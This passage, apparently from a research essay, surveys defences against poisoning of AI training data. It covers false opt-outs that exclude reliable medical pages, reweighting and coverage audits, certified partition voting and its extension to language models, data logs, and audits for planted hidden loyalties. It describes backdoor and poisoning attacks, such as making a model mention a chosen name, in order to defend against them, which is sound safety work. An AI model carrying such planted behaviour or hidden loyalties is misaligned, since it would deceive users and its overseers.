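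Refusals have removed 390 pages. Random removal would have left about 122 hospital and regulator pages, but only 40 remain, so the loss is far from random. The developer should account for pages from the same site being kept or removed together. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* does this by resampling its websites 100 times to estimate the uncertainty in each category's figures.

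The simplest repair is to reweight the remaining pages. Each weight in the last column is the old share divided by the new one, so every remaining hospital page would appear in training about three times as often. This restores the balance between kinds of source, though a sensible developer wouldn't restore unreliable sites to their old share if refusals had cut it. Reweighting also amplifies any labeling mistake. If one of the 40 hospital pages is on an expired domain that the copyist has bought, its false doses would count about three times as much.

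Reweighting can't restore a fact that appeared only on the withheld pages. Suppose a national register lists 50 heart drugs, and reliable pages gave the right dose for all of them before the refusals. Afterwards, the remaining reliable pages cover 38. Seven drugs now appear only on shops, forums and unreliable sites, and five appear nowhere. Repeating a page about aspirin three times teaches the model nothing about the 12 drugs that reliable pages no longer cover. Lowering the weight of the bad pages about the seven would reduce the harm, but the model might then learn no dose for those drugs.

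The developer has to get those 12 doses from another source. Suppose two of the hospitals that refused used to cover nine of them, and the regulator's leaflets cover the other three. The developer can then phone two hospitals instead of chasing 160 withheld hospital and regulator pages, which makes it much more practical to confirm doses directly and arrange licenses. The list of drugs must come from outside the crawl. Haas and colleagues dropped test questions when the publishers of their reference pages had opted out, and an audit built that way would have missed the same 12 drugs.

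Fan and colleagues came closest to testing replacement when they added back pages from medical sites that had opted out. This gave at most a small improvement, but the test was broad, so a handful of missing doses would barely have affected the result. No published study has run the whole procedure, from the audit to a repaired model.

### Votes across separate models

All these defences depend on somebody noticing a problem. Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences against poisoning, mostly from computer vision, into six families. A defence that searches the training data for suspicious examples can't detect a missing page. Deep Partition Aggregation is unusual because its guarantee covers removed examples as well as added ones.

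Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training examples into k groups, or partitions, and train a separate classifier on each. A hash of the example itself decides which group it joins, so adding or removing one example changes one group and leaves the rest exactly as they were. To classify something new, all k classifiers vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is certain to survive any

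r = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

additions or removals, rounded down. With 1,000 partitions and votes of 700 to 200, r is 250. Each change can at worst turn one of the winner's votes into a vote for the runner-up, which closes the gap by two, and 250 such changes leave a tie at 450. (If the runner-up would win a tie, the guarantee covers 249.) Nobody has to know which examples are bad. An example that an attacker alters in place counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the guarantee would cover 125 of those.

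Accuracy falls because each classifier learns from so little data. These are Levine and Feizi's results for two image collections. The guarantee is the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand.

| Collection | Partitions | Guarantee | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
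| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

More partitions help with digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, but with photographs they worsen both accuracy and the guarantee.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on 1.28 million images. They made each classifier narrower as the number of partitions grew, and training 16 classifiers took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Classifying 50,000 images took up to eight times as long. They estimate the largest usable number of partitions by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples the task requires.

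Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models. This is harder because a model writes one token at a time, and a change to an early token alters everything after it. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the models choose a different tool. The models' vote chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

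They also ran a real attack that poisoned a tenth of the human preference examples to make a model mention a chosen name or subject in its answers. A vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from as much as 49 per cent to below 6. This is encouraging because the guarantee covers far less than a tenth of the data.

In each of Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles, however, all the voting models began as copies of one pretrained model. Anything planted in that model's pretraining data, or missing from it, would affect every copy. To protect pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain each model separately. If a developer split Apertus's 15 trillion tokens into 1,000 groups, each model would see 15 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Fan and colleagues gave their small test models. Generating each word of an answer would then require running all thousand models. More computers would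 shorten the wait, but a thousand weak models voting together would still perform much worse than one strong model.

The method is also weakest for the facts that an exclusion attack threatens most. At most 20 of the 1,000 models would see any of the 20 pages on the unusual drug, and the other 980 would have no page about it to learn from. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that other methods share this weakness. Under the conjecture, if the best possible learner needs n ordinary examples to get an answer right, no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n bad ones. If a model needs ten pages about the unusual drug, it must train on about half of the corpus to see that many, so N/n is about 2. For a common drug with 20,000 pages, the limit would be near 2,000.

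If a large site opts out, each missing page counts as a change, so the total could exceed even the common drug's limit. A developer could keep each site within one partition, so that losing the site counted as one change. But then only one model would learn from each site, and that model would usually lose the vote.

### Data logs and audits after training

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a more extreme threat, in which an insider or a foreign state plants a hidden loyalty in an advanced model. It recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything they train on, audit each model after training, and prevent anyone from swapping the audited model for another. The author suspects leading companies do only the audits. The piece reports no experiments, and Forethought calls it a rough research note.

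Others have designed record-keeping systems. In *Atlas* (2025), software signs a description of each dataset and processing step, then adds it to a log that combines the hashes of all its entries into one value. Anyone who kept an earlier copy of that value could detect a later change to an old entry. *AIBoMGen* (2026) has a neutral platform record the input files and settings while training runs, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account of them.

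To be useful against exclusion, such a log would also have to list what the developer left out, because a log of the finished corpus alone would not show that anything was missing. Each entry would need the page's address, the signal that excluded it, the time the crawler read that signal, and a hash of the robots.txt file. If the hospital later reported an intrusion, the developer could find every page excluded because of the false line and fetch it again.

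*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cautions that a record of where data came from doesn't prove that a model trained on it. Even knowing the exact data wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will behave, because the training procedure matters too. Companies therefore need to audit models after training as well as keep logs. An audit for hidden triggers or loyalties would find nothing in a model that was never trained on the hospital's pages. Auditors would have to ask the model about the doses, using a list like the national register's.

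Forethought suggests improving defences through contests in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect it. Each time the attackers fail, they gain a new power, such as adding more data, practising against the defenders' filters, or inspecting a half-trained model. These powers all help attackers get data into the training set. The same contest could also let them keep data out with a limited number of false opt-outs, to test whether the defenders' coverage audit can detect the gaps.

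### How much testing each defence has had

The table shows how far each defence has been tested against each of the four moves. "Tested" means that researchers have run the defence against the kind of change the move causes, even if only on images or in fine-tuning. "Partly" means that they have tested the mechanism for another purpose, or measured only part of it. A dash means that the defence doesn't address the move. Partition voting treats a page lost to a false AI mark the same as one lost to a refusal, and it treats unmarked AI text the same as any other addition.

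| Defence | False refusal on good text | Bad text left open to training | False AI mark on human text | AI text without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal histories | Partly | Untested | – | – |
| Attribution to owner or platform | Partly | – | – | – |
| Signed grants | Untested | – | – | – |
| Fetching from several vantage points | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Content hashes | – | Partly | – | – |
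| Random or delayed snapshots | Untested | Partly | – | – |
| Limits on each operator | – | Untested | – | Untested |
| AI marks weighed with other evidence | – | – | Untested | Partly |
| Coverage audit, then replacement | Partly | Untested | Untested | – |
| Partition voting | Partly | Tested | Partly | Tested |
| Data logs and audits after training | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
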